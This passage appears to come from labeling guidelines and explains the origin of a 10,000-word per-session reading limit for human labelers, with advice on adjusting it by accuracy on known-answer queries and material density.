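The 10,000-word limit comes from the planned session length, not from an experiment. A project can raise it if accuracy on known-answer queries stays steady through the session, and should lower it if accuracy falls. Dense material may need a lower limit, since a page of a contract can be more tiring than a page of a pet owner's story. If a single document exceeds the limit, the labeler can read it in parts, with breaks, and should have no other queries that day.
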